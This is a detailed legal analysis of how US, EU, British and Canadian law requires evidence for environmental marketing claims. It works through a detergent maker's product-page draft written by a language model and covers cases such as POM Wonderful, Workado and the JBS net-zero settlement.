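The FTC promises to challenge only reasonable interpretations of a claim, so a firm doesn't need evidence for outlandish ones. When a language model writes the draft, someone has to read the finished page as a customer would, with its headings and pictures in place, because checking each sentence against the evidence file won't catch a message that two sentences convey together.

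### Vague wording that still persuades

If specific claims need evidence and puffery doesn't, firms have a reason to be vague. Language models make vague claims easy to write. When Chuang and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to stay accurate, it still added green buzzwords to companies' climate disclosures. An employee who tells a model to remove every unsupported number may get back vague text about "environmental stewardship".

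The law excuses puffery because reasonable people don't rely on it. In *Earth Island*, the D.C. Court of Appeals conceded that consumers might dismiss talk of being "more sustainable" as "vacuous corporate jargon", but doubted that they would. Companies like Coca-Cola work so hard to look environmentally friendly, the court reasoned, that even vague assurances seem to affect buyers.

The court inferred this from what companies do, without measuring how consumers respond. Companies also spend heavily on jingles, which sell products without stating facts. Spending on green language shows that companies expect it to persuade, but not that readers take it as information. The Auckland students' preference for ChatGPT's greenwashed statements is some evidence that such text influences readers, though that experiment did not separate vague praise from specific statements. A better test would show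 shoppers a vague phrase and ask what, if anything, they now believe about the product.

Vague environmental wording about a product rarely avoids the need for evidence under the Green Guides, because the FTC reads a broad environmental term as many claims at once. Vague wording about a company, as in corporate branding, is less likely to need evidence. It would usually need none if courts adopted the position in the FTC's brief, and New York City's law may not cover it at all if the company isn't using it to sell consumer goods. The European Union instead bans many generic environmental claims outright.

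### The five detergent phrases, by type

No phrase in the detergent maker's draft can safely be treated as puffery. The table applies to each phrase as it would appear on the product page without further explanation.

| Phrase | Type | What readers may also infer |
|---|---|---|
| "eco-friendly" | Generic environmental claim, conveying several implied claims | The detergent has wide environmental benefits and does no significant harm |
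| "made from recycled plastic" | Objective claim | The whole bottle is recycled |
| "cuts carbon emissions by 12%" | Objective claim | The figure covers everything from manufacture to the wash itself |
| "tests show it biodegrades in 28 days" | Two objective claims, about the detergent and about tests | It breaks down as quickly in a river as in the laboratory |
| "carbon neutral by 2030" | Statement of a goal, with an implied claim about the present | The firm has a workable plan and has started on it |

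"Eco-friendly" is the phrase whose type depends most on where it appears. The FTC's brief would support calling it puffery in a television advertisement that is about the maker's values and doesn't show the detergent.

"Carbon neutral by 2030" is the hardest to classify because nobody can prove today what will be true in 2030. The NAD has long required proof for such goals, and asks whether the company has a reasonable plan and is taking steps to carry it out. In *Earth Island*, the court thought consumers could be misled if Coca-Cola was not serious about its packaging goals. But in February 2025, a New York court dismissed the state's case against the meat company JBS over its slogan "Net Zero by 2040" because it didn't think consumers would understand the slogan as a commitment. JBS still settled for $1.1 million that November and agreed to describe its plans as goals. A model could undo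 that change in a single rewrite by turning "we aim to be" into "we will be".

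## The United States rule that evidence must come before the claim

If the detergent maker published its draft in the United States, the FTC could ask what evidence the maker had for each phrase on the day the page went live. It would probably ask in private. In its 1984 policy statement, the FTC replaced public demands to whole industries, which had cost a lot and achieved little, with questions to individual companies, backed by a formal legal demand if needed.

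The rule behind such a request comes from a case about sunburn. Pfizer had advertised that a product called Un-Burn stopped the pain of sunburned skin, and the FTC complained that the company had no scientific basis for this, as Quimbee's *In re Pfizer, Inc* recounts. In its 1972 decision, the FTC announced that an advertiser needs a reasonable basis even for a claim that is true. Pfizer's advertisements had not deceived anyone about scientific testing, according to a 1973 note in the *Duke Law Journal*, *The Pfizer Reasonable Basis Test*, so the FTC called the lack of a basis unfair instead. Within a few years it was calling the same failure deceptive too, according to Shaheen, Mudge and Russell (2011), in *Has the FTC Changed the Game on Advertising Substantiation?*

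### Having evidence and relying on it

Under the 1984 statement, a firm breaks the law if it does not "possess and rely upon" a reasonable basis before it publishes an objective claim. Both verbs describe the firm, so what the copywriter had read doesn't matter, and a firm should be able to rely on evidence that its language model was never given. Suppose the model writes, without evidence, that a bottle contains 50% recycled plastic. If an employee finds the same figure in the firm's record for the bottle and approves the sentence because of it, the firm has possessed and relied on that record before publishing.

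The outcome is less clear if nobody opened the record. The maker possessed the evidence but can't have relied on it, so on a literal reading it has broken the rule, even though the claim is true and the evidence is good. The FTC's wording gives that reading some support, since it refers to a reasonable basis for believing a claim, and a firm that publishes drafts unread has no beliefs about them. But the buyers have lost nothing, so a case seems unlikely. A dated note of who checked the claim against the record would remove the doubt.

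All of this is inference from the wording, because the FTC wrote its statement decades before anyone drafted a label with a language model. But it is settled that a firm with no evidence at all is liable.

### Whether a model's answer is evidence

If an employee asks the model whether the 28-day phrase is true, the model might reply that detergents of this kind usually break down within four weeks. That reply is very unlikely to count as a reasonable basis, because a model with no data on this detergent can only generalise from others. Shaheen and colleagues quote a 1977 decision in which the FTC treated a product claim as a promise that the advertiser was not relying on "mere surmise or wishful thinking".

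For claims about health, safety or how well a product works, the FTC has generally required "competent and reliable scientific evidence". FTC (2016), a policy statement on homeopathic medicines, defines this as tests, analyses, research or studies. Qualified people must have conducted and evaluated them objectively, and the profession must accept them as likely to give accurate results, so a chatbot's reply does not qualify.

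A citation supplied by a model is only a lead, because the paper may not exist or may concern a different product. The paper becomes evidence if someone at the firm obtains it, reads it and confirms that it applies before the firm publishes the claim, even though a model found it. If the firm first opens the paper after the FTC's letter arrives, it is probably too late, even if the paper came out years earlier. The firm could argue that it already "possessed" the paper because the model had trained on it. That argument looks weak, because the firm could not have produced the paper from the model on request and nobody there had assessed its quality.

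Advice from human experts is more likely to satisfy the rule than a language model's assessment. The FTC accused Lane Labs, which sold a calcium supplement and a male fertility supplement, of breaching an earlier order by making claims without scientific evidence. Shaheen and colleagues report that a federal trial court sided with the company in 2009 because it had taken expert advice before relying on published studies. An appeals court sent the case back a year later for a closer look at each claim, so the ruling is a weak precedent. Still, the company had called experts who could defend their opinions under cross-examination, which a language model cannot do.

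A model can help a firm prepare evidence. If it calculates a 12% fall in emissions from meter readings, the evidence is the readings and the calculation, which another person can repeat. Whether that is enough depends on whether specialists would accept the method.

### The six factors

When an advertisement doesn't mention any particular support, the FTC decides how much evidence is reasonable by weighing six factors. It uses them to compare costs and benefits and gives no formula for combining them.

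| Factor | How it affects the evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Type of claim | A health claim or a precise figure usually needs more than a general description |
| Product | Drugs and hazardous goods need more than most household products |
| Consequences of a false claim | The risk of injury or damage to property raises the requirement |
| Benefits of a truthful claim | A requirement set too high could keep useful information from buyers |
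| Cost of developing the evidence | Very expensive tests are a reason to accept something less |
| What experts consider reasonable | The normal practice of the field is the starting point |

Lawyers call these the Pfizer factors, although the 1972 decision listed only five considerations, including how far consumers rely on the claim. The 1984 statement left out consumer reliance and added the benefits of a truthful claim and the opinion of experts.

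The factors are easy to apply to a claim that the detergent removes red wine at 20 degrees. A false claim does little harm, but the test is cheap, since it only involves staining some cloth and washing it, so the maker would have no good reason to skip it. Biodegradability costs more to test, but recognised laboratory methods exist, so an expert would expect a result from one of them.

Language models affect the first factor most. A model can easily turn "cleans well" into "removes 99% of stains", which needs much better evidence. The cost factor helps the firm little here, because it concerns the cost of testing, which cheaper writing does not change.

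### Claims that mention tests

An advertiser who writes "tests prove" or "studies show" must have at least the support it advertises, and the six factors do not reduce that amount. Lawyers use the term "establishment claim" for a statement that science has proved a benefit, and "efficacy claim" for a plain statement that the product works.

Some establishment claims specify a kind of proof, such as "two laboratory studies", and the advertiser must have exactly that proof. For less specific claims, such as "medically proven", the advertiser needs enough evidence to satisfy scientists in the field. Pictures can also imply scientific support, and Shaheen and colleagues mention people in lab coats as an example.

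A model can raise the level of evidence the law requires by adding a short phrase that an editor takes for style, such as "lab-tested", "clinically proven" or "research shows". These phrases are common in the advertising that models train on. An employee who is checking whether a detergent works may not check whether it was tested in a laboratory.

If the advertiser removes the words, the six factors apply to the claim again, and the advertiser may still need a test. The advertiser can also describe a particular study in enough detail for buyers to judge it themselves. Such a description does not necessarily imply that science has settled the question.

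### Pomegranate juice and clinical trials

The D.C. Circuit thoroughly examined the strict standard for health claims in *POM Wonderful, LLC v. Federal Trade Commission* (2015). This is the federal appeals court in Washington, separate from the local court that decided *Earth Island*. POM sold pomegranate juice and supplements. From 2003 to 2010 it promoted medical studies as showing that its products could treat, prevent or reduce the risk of heart disease, prostate cancer and erectile dysfunction. POM lost even though it had an unusually large amount of evidence, with more than $35 million spent by the company, its owners and an affiliated company on research at 44 institutions.

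The studies did not support the advertisements' claims. In a trial on erectile dysfunction, 47% of the men reported an improvement with the juice and 32% with a placebo, which POM advertised as a 50% greater likelihood of improvement. Those figures came from a single unvalidated question. POM left out that the validated questionnaire in the same trial showed no improvement. For heart disease, POM kept promoting a small early study after two larger ones had contradicted it.

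A model asked to find research supporting a health claim can easily leave out contrary studies, because the request is for support. An employee who confirms that every citation is real would not notice the omission.

The FTC had found that experts in these fields would require randomized controlled trials, which assign participants by chance to receive the product or join a comparison group. The court upheld that finding for both efficacy and establishment claims, so POM's disease claims would have needed such trials even without any mention of science. The court reviewed the finding deferentially, asking only whether substantial evidence supported it. The FTC had not decided what evidence general nutrition and health claims require.

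POM had called some results "promising", "initial" or "preliminary". The FTC thought these words put a positive spin on the studies, and the court accepted that they didn't work as disclaimers. A clear statement that the evidence was inconclusive might have been enough. Language models readily produce phrases like "promising research suggests", which firms shouldn't treat as protection.

POM also complained that trials were too expensive. The court replied that a company in that position can make a weaker claim and disclose the limits of its research. A retailer whose model writes a million product pages would probably get the same answer if it said that it couldn't afford to gather evidence for each one.

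The company won on one point. The FTC had ordered it to have at least two randomized trials before making any disease claim, and the court reduced this to one. The court reasoned that a single large, well-run trial can be conclusive, and that a fixed minimum of two might keep valuable and truthful information from consumers. The constitutional protection of commercial speech requires a "reasonable fit" between a restriction and its purpose, and the FTC had failed to show one.

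The most important part of the ruling for machine-written text is that the FTC doesn't need to prove knowledge when it seeks only an order to stop. POM's former president, Matthew Tupper, argued that the FTC had not proved he knew the advertisements were misleading, but the court held that the law has no exception for "unwitting disseminators". None of POM's advertisements involved a language model, but it follows quite directly from the ruling that a firm would have no defence against such an order on the ground that it did not know its model had invented a test result.

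### Evidence gathered after publication

Besides persuading the FTC not to bring a case over a true claim, later evidence has two other uses under the 1984 statement.

One use of later evidence is to judge whether the original evidence was adequate. Suppose the 2025 emissions study had sampled only a few production runs, and a larger study later got the same result. The larger study would show that the small sample hadn't mattered. This only works if the firm had some evidence when it made the claim. The maker had no biodegradability test, so the FTC will not accept one it commissions now as a substitute for prior evidence.

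The other use comes at the end of a case, when the FTC may impose a narrower order if evidence first offered at trial suggests that the claim is true. All three uses are discretionary, and the FTC will not delay a case while a firm runs the missing test.

Many firms probably publish a claim before discovering that a language model invented it. They should take the claim down while they test it, because leaving it up means knowingly publishing a claim without evidence.

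### Workado and the 98% claim

*In the Matter of Workado, LLC* shows how the FTC examines a numerical claim. Workado sold tools for creating marketing content, including a detector that was supposed to tell whether a person or an AI system had written a text. It advertised the detector as 98.3% accurate on text from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Bard. The claim was about AI, but the case did not involve advertising copy written by a model.

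Students in Norway had built the model inside Workado's detector for an undergraduate thesis and put it online with their test results. They had trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. Workado ran no tests of its own. It took its accuracy figure from the students' results on academic text, although its customers mostly wanted to check marketing copy and other plain language.

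The FTC compared the test conditions with those in the advertisement. The students' best accuracy was 74.5% on a mixture of human and AI-written non-academic text, and their model recognised non-academic AI-written text only 53.2% of the time. The 98.3% may have been a good result for research abstracts, but it was not evidence for the product Workado sold.

People can also drop qualifications when they summarize figures. The FTC's April 2025 press release gave the lower figure, 53%, as the accuracy rate on "general-purpose content" without saying that it covered only the AI-written part.

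The FTC's August 2025 order requires Workado to have and rely on timely evidence when it first makes a claim about an AI-content detector, and each time it repeats the claim. Workado must also keep the underlying data and anything that contradicts the claim, including customer complaints. The order binds only Workado, which settled without admitting the allegations, so no court tested the FTC's reasoning.

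Two advocacy groups wanted the FTC to also require independent testing. The FTC declined, saying the duty to hold reliable evidence was enough. An earlier FTC analysis, *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), described a further duty to post a summary of the evidence on the company's website. The final order omits that duty, although its definitions still refer to it.

When a firm uses a language model to write claims, the model may take an accurate number from a supplier's data sheet and apply it to a product or use that the supplier never tested. The claim looks well supported because the data sheet is real, and a reader has to check the test conditions to find the mismatch.

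### A shopping assistant that publishes as it writes

A shop can hold a product page until an employee has checked its claims against the evidence file, but a chat assistant's claims reach customers as soon as the model writes them, so no employee can check them first.

The 1984 statement makes no exception for claims produced quickly, so the firm would need evidence in advance for any factual claim the assistant might make about a product. The firm can approve a list of statements beforehand, each with its supporting document, and restrict the assistant to those. It could then say that it relied on the evidence when it approved the list. If the assistant composes its own answers from the evidence file, the firm has the evidence, but an answer may go beyond it. For example, the assistant may paraphrase "contains ingredients that biodegrade" as "biodegradable".

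The customer's question also affects what the answer means. If someone asks whether the detergent will harm a septic tank, a bare "no" is an objective claim that it won't. The firm could hardly argue that the subject doesn't matter to buyers, because the buyer raised it. The FTC normally asks how a significant minority of reasonable consumers would understand an advertisement. For a private conversation, it would presumably ask how reasonable customers would understand the answer, given the question.

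The FTC is unlikely to bring a case over one bad answer and more likely to pursue a pattern. The transcripts would be the main record of what the firm claimed, so a firm that deletes them would find it hard to show that its evidence matched its answers. How these rules apply to a live assistant is still inference, apart from the basic requirement that evidence come before the claim.

### Competitors, states and customers

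The FTC can win on missing evidence alone. Other plaintiffs usually have to prove more.

| Plaintiff | What the plaintiff must prove | Is missing evidence enough? |
|---|---|---|
| FTC | An objective claim that matters to buyers and had no reasonable basis at publication | Yes |
| Competitor | A false or misleading claim that matters to buyers, and harm to the competitor's business | Usually not |
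| State attorney general | A deceptive or, in many states, unfair practice | In some states |
| Customer | A false or misleading claim and, usually, a resulting loss | Generally not |

Competitors can sue under the Lanham Act, the federal law on trademarks and false advertising. The Supreme Court held in *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2014) that plaintiffs must have suffered harm to their reputation or sales, which excludes ordinary customers. A rival detergent maker could run its own test to show that a detergent advertised as biodegradable does not biodegrade. If the claim is accurate but misleading, the rival normally needs a survey or similar evidence of how buyers understood it.

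A competitor suing over an advertisement usually can't win just by showing that the advertiser had no evidence, but there are two exceptions. First, when an advertisement says that tests prove something, the competitor can win by showing that the tests don't prove it, as a federal appeals court held in *Castrol v. Quaker State* (1992). Second, another appeals court, in *Novartis v. Johnson & Johnson-Merck* (2002), allowed judges to treat a completely unsubstantiated claim as false without further proof. A claim fabricated by a language model could fit the second exception unusually well, because it may have no basis at all, while human copywriters usually start from at least some thin basis.

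A competitor can also avoid court by complaining to the NAD, where the advertiser has to produce the evidence for its claim. The process is voluntary. The FTC does not have to agree with the outcome, so approval by a self-regulatory body does not automatically protect a firm from FTC action.

State attorneys general enforce their states' consumer protection laws, generally without having to show that a particular customer lost money. Many of these laws, including the District of Columbia's, direct courts to consider the FTC's interpretations, so an attorney general can argue that a claim without a reasonable basis is deceptive in itself. California also lets its attorney general and local prosecutors demand the evidence behind an advertiser's factual claims.

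Customers can't sue under the FTC Act, so they use state law. In 2003 a California appeals court ruled against a group that had sued King Bio, a maker of homeopathic remedies. The group wanted the company to prove that its products worked, but the court held that the group had to prove they didn't. A customer who sued the detergent maker over a plain claim of biodegradability would likewise have to prove that the detergent doesn't biodegrade. A claim that "tests show" it does is easier to attack, because there are no tests, so the claim is false even if the detergent biodegrades.

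California also requires a business that uses a phrase like "environmentally friendly" to keep written support for it and provide that support to any member of the public who asks. A customer there can therefore check whether the business has any support before deciding whether to sue.

### Verdicts on the detergent draft

None of the five phrases should appear on the product page as the model wrote them, but the maker can keep two in a narrower form.

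"Tests show it biodegrades in 28 days" is the clearest violation. The maker has no test, so the statement about tests is false and the statement about the detergent has no basis. Deleting "tests show" would fix only the first problem. The maker has to run a suitable test before publishing any version of the claim.

The claim "Made from recycled plastic" is unsupported because buyers may think it describes the whole bottle, and the maker's own record shows that only part of the bottle is recycled. The claim is also misleading, so a competitor or customer could challenge it too. "Bottle made with 50% recycled plastic by weight, excluding cap" would be lawful if the record is reliable and describes the bottles now on sale.

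"Cuts carbon emissions by 12%" has the same fault as Workado's 98.3% claim, because both apply a real result to something the study didn't measure. The maker could instead write that manufacturing emissions per wash are 12% lower than for its 2022 formula. The study would then support the claim, provided that specialists accept its method and the formula hasn't changed since the study.

"Eco-friendly" should be removed, because one bottle record and one manufacturing study are far less support than such a broad term needs under the Green Guides.

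"Carbon neutral by 2030" is probably unlawful too, though this is less certain. If buyers take it to mean that the maker has a workable plan, the maker needs one before it publishes, and its file contains none. A court that followed the JBS ruling might not read the phrase that way. "We aim to be carbon neutral by 2030" would be a more modest claim, but the maker would still be announcing an aim without having worked out how to reach it.

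## Rules on environmental claims in the European Union, Britain and Canada

In the United States, the detergent maker could print "eco-friendly" on its bottle if it had enough evidence, though hardly any firm does. In the European Union, it would need official recognition, usually an ecolabel, to use the term on its own, and its own test results would not be enough.

This rule comes from the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/825* (2024), which has applied since 27 September 2026. A directive requires the EU's member states to pass matching national laws, which firms must then obey. The 2024 directive amends the *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005), which prohibits misleading marketing to consumers. The European Environmental Bureau (EEB) reports in *New EU greenwashing law makes sustainable shopping easier* that many governments were late in passing their laws. Greenwashing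 is still prohibited in those countries because the older directive already covers it, as the European Commission points out in its *Questions & Answers* (2026), a guide to the new rules that does not bind the courts.

The directive defines an environmental claim as a voluntary commercial message, in words or pictures, which states or implies that a product, brand or firm benefits the environment, has no effect on it, does less damage than others, or has reduced its impact over time. An authority can act against blacklisted practices without showing that they influenced anyone. For all other practices, it has to show that an average consumer would probably have decided differently without them.

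The definition covers only voluntary messages to consumers, so compulsory sustainability reports usually fall outside it. If an employee asks a model to turn such a report into product copy, these rules apply to the statements taken from it, even if the model copies them word for word.

### Generic claims

The blacklist now includes making a generic environmental claim without being able to demonstrate "recognised excellent environmental performance". The 2024 directive's examples of generic claims include "eco-friendly", "green", "energy efficient" and "biodegradable".

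A firm can show such performance in three ways. The product can have the EU Ecolabel, have an officially recognised national or regional ecolabel such as Germany's Blue Angel, or reach the top level under another EU law, such as class A on the energy label. The directive refers to performance that complies with an ecolabel's rules, but the European Commission reads this to mean that the product must have been awarded the label. The recognition must also cover everything the claim implies. A firm can't call a product "biodegradable" because of an ecolabel whose criteria don't cover biodegradability, and it can't base "sustainable" on an ecolabel alone, because the word also suggests things such as good treatment of workers.

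A firm without an ecolabel can make a specific claim instead of a generic one. For example, it can replace "climate-friendly packaging" with a statement that all the energy used to make the packaging came from renewable sources. The details must be clear and prominent on the same medium as the claim, such as the package or web page. A link to a definition elsewhere, which satisfied the American court in the Evian case, would probably not be enough.

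The European blacklist reverses the incentive to be vague. An American firm that replaces an unsupported number with vague praise may end up with puffery. In Europe, the same edit can turn a claim the firm might have been able to prove into one the blacklist prohibits.

### Claims about parts, offsets and labels

The second ban covers claims about a whole product or business that are true of only part of it. The directive's example is a product "made with recycled material" when only its packaging is recycled. A firm also breaks this rule if it implies that it uses only renewable energy while several of its sites still burn fossil fuels.

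The third ban covers claims that a product has a neutral, reduced or positive effect on the climate because of offsetting, which means paying for emission cuts or carbon storage elsewhere. An airline that pays for trees in a rainforest can't call a flight climate neutral on that basis. It may still advertise that it funds the trees, as long as the advertising isn't misleading. The ban does not cover a company's claims about itself, though the general rules do.

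A language model can break this rule without inventing anything. For example, a spreadsheet might subtract the offsets a firm bought from a detergent's emissions and show a net total of zero. If a model uses that total to describe the product as "carbon-neutral detergent", the claim is prohibited even though it matches the source.

The fourth ban covers sustainability labels that are not backed by a public authority or a certification scheme. A scheme must publish its requirements, be open on fair terms to every firm that meets them, and have a way to withdraw the label. A firm may own the scheme behind its own label, but someone independent of both the firm and the scheme's owner must monitor compliance. An image generator that puts a leaf-shaped seal on a bottle may therefore have created an illegal label. The blacklist already covered invented approvals, such as the "GRI-checked" status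 that ChatGPT made up.

Another entry bars firms from presenting something the law requires of every product in a category as a distinctive feature of their own. A "phosphate-free" claim that a model might add to a detergent page comes close to breaking this rule. EU law tightly limits phosphates in household laundry detergents but does not ban them, so the maker could argue that the claim describes a real difference.

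### Promises about the future

Claims about future environmental performance are not on the blacklist, so authorities judge them case by case. A firm making such a claim needs clear and verifiable public commitments, and a detailed, realistic plan with measurable targets, deadlines and resources. An independent expert must check progress regularly, and consumers must be able to see the findings.

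The company can publish the plan on a website that customers reach through a QR code. The European Commission accepts private auditors and consultancies as experts and suggests a review every year or two. Softer wording is unlikely to help much. In New York, JBS agreed to describe its climate plans as goals, but "we aim to be carbon neutral" is still a claim about future performance, so in Europe it would presumably also need a plan and an expert to review it.

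### Evidence on request, and penalties

A specific claim about the present, such as a 12% cut in emissions, falls under an older rule, Article 12 of the 2005 directive. It lets courts and authorities require a trader to produce evidence that a factual claim is accurate, if this seems appropriate in the circumstances. If the evidence is missing or insufficient, they can treat the claim as inaccurate.

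Article 12 doesn't set a date by which the evidence must exist. A detergent maker could therefore have a defence even if it tested for biodegradability only after an authority wrote to it, provided the detergent passed. The FTC would reject that defence. Waiting is still a considerable risk, since a 28-day test may not finish before the authority's deadline and the detergent may fail.

The rule also helps competitors in Europe, who can bring civil cases in which the court has the same powers and can make the advertiser prove that its claim is true. In the United States, a competitor usually has to prove that the claim is false.

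Each EU member state sets its own penalties, within limits. When national authorities act together against an infringement that affects consumers in several countries, the maximum fine must be at least 4% of the firm's annual turnover in those countries, or at least €2 million if the authorities can't establish the turnover.

The new rules also apply to goods packaged before September 2026. The European Commission suggests covering old claims with stickers and expects authorities to consider whether a firm has made reasonable efforts. A retailer will have a weaker case for leniency over claims on a web page, because it can correct them in minutes.

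### The Green Claims Directive

The EU had planned a second law to regulate the evidence behind environmental claims. The Green Claims Directive, which the Commission proposed in March 2023, would have required an accredited independent body to verify these claims before firms published them. According to the European Parliament's *Substantiating and communicating green claims*, firms would have had to base each claim on recognised scientific evidence and show that the effect mattered over the product's life cycle. They would also have had to state whether the claim covered all or part of the product, and check whether an improvement in one respect made something else significantly worse.

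For machine-written text, advance verification would have mattered more than any ban on specific words. A model could still have produced large numbers of pages quickly, but a verifier would have had to approve any environmental claims in them first.

Parliament approved its version in March 2024 by 467 votes to 65, and national governments agreed on theirs that June. The two sides then held two rounds of negotiations. On 20 June 2025, three days before the third and final round was due, the Commission unexpectedly announced that it intended to withdraw the proposal, and that round never took place. The proposal then remained formally pending for more than a year.

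The European Commission has effectively abandoned the proposed Green Claims Directive. On 4 November 2026, its *Commission work programme 2027* (2026) proposed withdrawing bills that had failed to win enough support. Bonini (2026) puts their number at 18 in *EU to continue its simplification efforts in 2027*. The Austrian Economic Chamber welcomed the directive's inclusion among them in a press release (WKÖ, 2026).

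WKÖ objected mainly to the cost. Some claims would have needed a full life-cycle analysis, which takes a lot of data, time and money, and verification would have added fees and delays. Rainer Trefelik, who represents retailers there, predicted that firms would have dropped their claims or taken products off the shelves. In 2025 the Commission objected more narrowly that the law would burden 30 million microenterprises, Fashion Dive reported.

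Supporters replied that the negotiators had already dealt with much of this. Sandro Gozi, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, said the text took account of simplification and of small firms. *Green Claims Directive*, a statement by Parliament's centre-left Socialists and Democrats group, called the planned withdrawal "political sabotage" of a law on which both sides were close to agreement. According to figures the EEB cites to argue for action, three in four products on the EU market carry a green claim, and over half of these claims are vague, misleading or unfounded.

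The cost argument is weaker than it first appears, because the proposal did not require a full life-cycle analysis for every claim and the governments' version exempted some simpler claims from outside verification. The objection about delay is harder to answer, because a small firm with an accurate claim would have had to wait and pay like everyone else, and might well have chosen not to make the claim. The EEB's figures combine vague claims with unfounded ones, so they support the bans that survived better than they support verification. The bans cover many of the vague claims but mostly miss precise, invented numbers, which language models produce easily and verification would have caught.

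### Bans without a settled method of proof

With only the first law in force, firms complain that they face bans without knowing how to prove the claims they are still allowed to make. Gros (2026) writes in *Brussels has a one-legged plan to fight greenwashing* that companies will have "no clear way of proving they're true".

An ecolabel is a settled way to prove a generic claim, though not every firm can get one. For specific claims, the directive doesn't prescribe which stages of a product's life a carbon figure must include, which data are good enough or what the comparison should be. Courts and authorities decide whether the evidence is sufficient, so a study that satisfies one country's regulator might not satisfy another's. The line between generic and specific claims is also uncertain. *EU Commission publishes FAQ on the Empowering Consumers Directive*, by the law firm Bird & Bird,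 finds that the Commission's guidance on this point "does not provide much more substance".

American firms have faced similar uncertainty since 1972, because the "reasonable basis" standard does not specify a method either. They can at least ask what evidence experts in the field would accept, which is also a sensible approach in Europe. A narrow claim supported by a recognised test is the least likely to fail in any jurisdiction.

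### Britain

Britain has not copied the EU's new bans, so the term "eco-friendly" is not automatically unlawful on a British label. Britain's main law on environmental claims is the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, whose rules on unfair marketing took effect in April 2025. These rules derive from the EU's 2005 directive and prohibit misleading statements and omissions in much the same general terms.

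The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces the Act, explained its approach to environmental claims in the Green Claims Code of 2021. The Code is guidance and has six principles:

1. Claims must be truthful and accurate.
2. They must be clear and unambiguous.
3. They must not omit or hide important information.
4. Comparisons must be fair and meaningful.
5. Claims must consider the full life cycle of the product or service.
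6. Firms must be able to substantiate them.

The last principle calls for robust, credible and up-to-date evidence. Together with the fifth, it makes an unqualified "eco-friendly" claim nearly as hard to defend in Britain as under the American Green Guides.

Enforcement changed most in 2025. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority used to need a court to find that a firm had broken consumer law. It can now decide this itself and fine the firm up to £300,000 or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

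The clearest British rule on when advertisers must have evidence is in the advertising industry's own code, which requires them to hold documentary evidence for objective claims before publishing them. The Advertising Standards Authority, which applies the code, can have an advertisement withdrawn but cannot impose fines.

British firms have to follow EU rules when they sell to consumers in the EU. In *EmpCo* (2026), Wong, of the climate consultancy South Pole, urges them to take note. A firm that generates one English product page for both markets has to write it to the stricter standard.

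### Canada

Canadian law is closer to the American approach, and in one respect stricter. The Competition Act has long required firms to base claims about a product's performance on an "adequate and proper test". In June 2024, Parliament added two provisions on environmental claims. One requires such a test for claims that a product protects or restores the environment or mitigates climate change. The other requires "adequate and proper substantiation in accordance with internationally recognized methodology" for similar claims about a business or its activities. Under both, the firm must prove that it had the required support.

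Canada's Competition Act doesn't define an "adequate and proper test". Courts consider whether the test suits what the claim conveys. They also require the firm to have run the test before making the claim, so even a true claim can break the rule. In 2014 a court ordered the telephone company Rogers to pay C$500,000 for claiming fewer dropped calls without first testing the claim in some cities, although the claim was not misleading.

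The maximum penalty for a company is the greater of C$10 million (C$15 million for a repeat offence) and three times the benefit it gained from the conduct. If the benefit cannot reasonably be calculated, 3% of worldwide annual revenue is used instead. A firm that proves it exercised due diligence avoids the fine, but the Competition Tribunal or a court can still order it to stop the conduct. Firms that use models therefore have a financial reason to keep records of their checks.

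Firms did not know which methods counted as internationally recognised under the provision on businesses, and some stopped talking about the environment. Pathways Alliance, a group of oil sands companies, removed the content from its website. In its November 2025 budget, the government conceded that parts of the rules were creating uncertainty and leading some firms to slow or reverse their environmental efforts. Bill C-15, which implements the budget, deletes the reference to internationally recognised methodology and restricts private parties' ability to bring greenwashing cases. It keeps the requirement for adequate and proper substantiation and does not change the testing rule for products.

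Canada and the EU both retreated from their most ambitious rules on proof. The Commission gave up on requiring claims to be verified before publication, for lack of support in the European Parliament and among national governments. Canada dropped a reference to methods that it had never specified.

| | European Union | Britain | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the law bans | Misleading claims; generic claims without recognised excellent performance; whole-product claims true of a part; product claims based on offsets; uncertified labels | Misleading claims and omissions | False or misleading claims; untested environmental claims about products; unsubstantiated ones about businesses |
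| Evidence needed | An ecolabel or equivalent for generic claims; a plan and an independent expert for future claims; otherwise, whatever satisfies the court or authority | Robust, credible and up-to-date evidence, according to the Green Claims Code | An adequate and proper test for products; adequate and proper substantiation for businesses |
| When | On request for specific claims; recognition, certification and plans must be in place when the claim appears | On request by law; before publication under the advertising industry's code | Before publication |
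| Maximum penalty | Varies by country; in coordinated cross-border cases, at least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned | £300,000 or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | C$10 million (C$15 million for repeat offences) or three times the benefit, whichever is higher; 3% of worldwide revenue replaces the benefit if nobody can calculate it |

### What a word filter can enforce

A word filter searches a model's draft for listed terms and blocks or flags them. It works best for the EU's ban on generic claims, because the firm can settle the most important fact, whether the product has an ecolabel that covers the term, before the model writes anything. If there is no ecolabel, the filter can block "eco-friendly" on every page.

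A filter built from the directive's list of generic terms will make mistakes. The list only gives examples, so the filter would miss "kind to rivers", and a crude one would also block "green apple scent". If an employee sends a blocked sentence back to the model for rewriting, the model may well return a synonym that isn't on the list.

The filter can allow only the names of labels the firm has permission to use, though somebody has to check the pictures separately. It can flag "carbon neutral", but only the firm's emissions accounts show whether a "reduced footprint" depends on offsets. Some firms may prefer to block all such phrases and lose the occasional lawful claim. The filter can also easily find phrases like "by 2030" and prompt for the plan, but it can't judge whether the plan is realistic.

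A word list cannot enforce the ban on claims about a whole product that are true of only part of it. "Made with recycled material" is lawful if the whole product is recycled and unlawful if only the box is. Detecting a legal requirement presented as a special feature takes knowledge of the law for that type of product, and a specific number can be verified only against the evidence file.

### European verdicts on the detergent draft

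The directive lists "eco-friendly" as a generic claim, and the maker has no ecolabel, so the claim is unlawful. Adding "bottle made with 50% recycled plastic" beside it might make the claim specific, but the maker could then be accused of praising the whole detergent for a feature of its packaging. Even with an ecolabel, the maker might not be allowed to put "eco-friendly" on the bottle. Many detergents carry hazard warnings under the EU's chemicals rules, and the European Commission notes that the label or packaging of such a product can't include statements like "ecological" or "non-polluting".

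"Made from recycled plastic" closely resembles the directive's example of a claim that is true of only part of a product, because half the bottle and perhaps the cap are not recycled. As in the United States, the maker can state the 50% figure, exclude the cap from the claim and keep the record ready.

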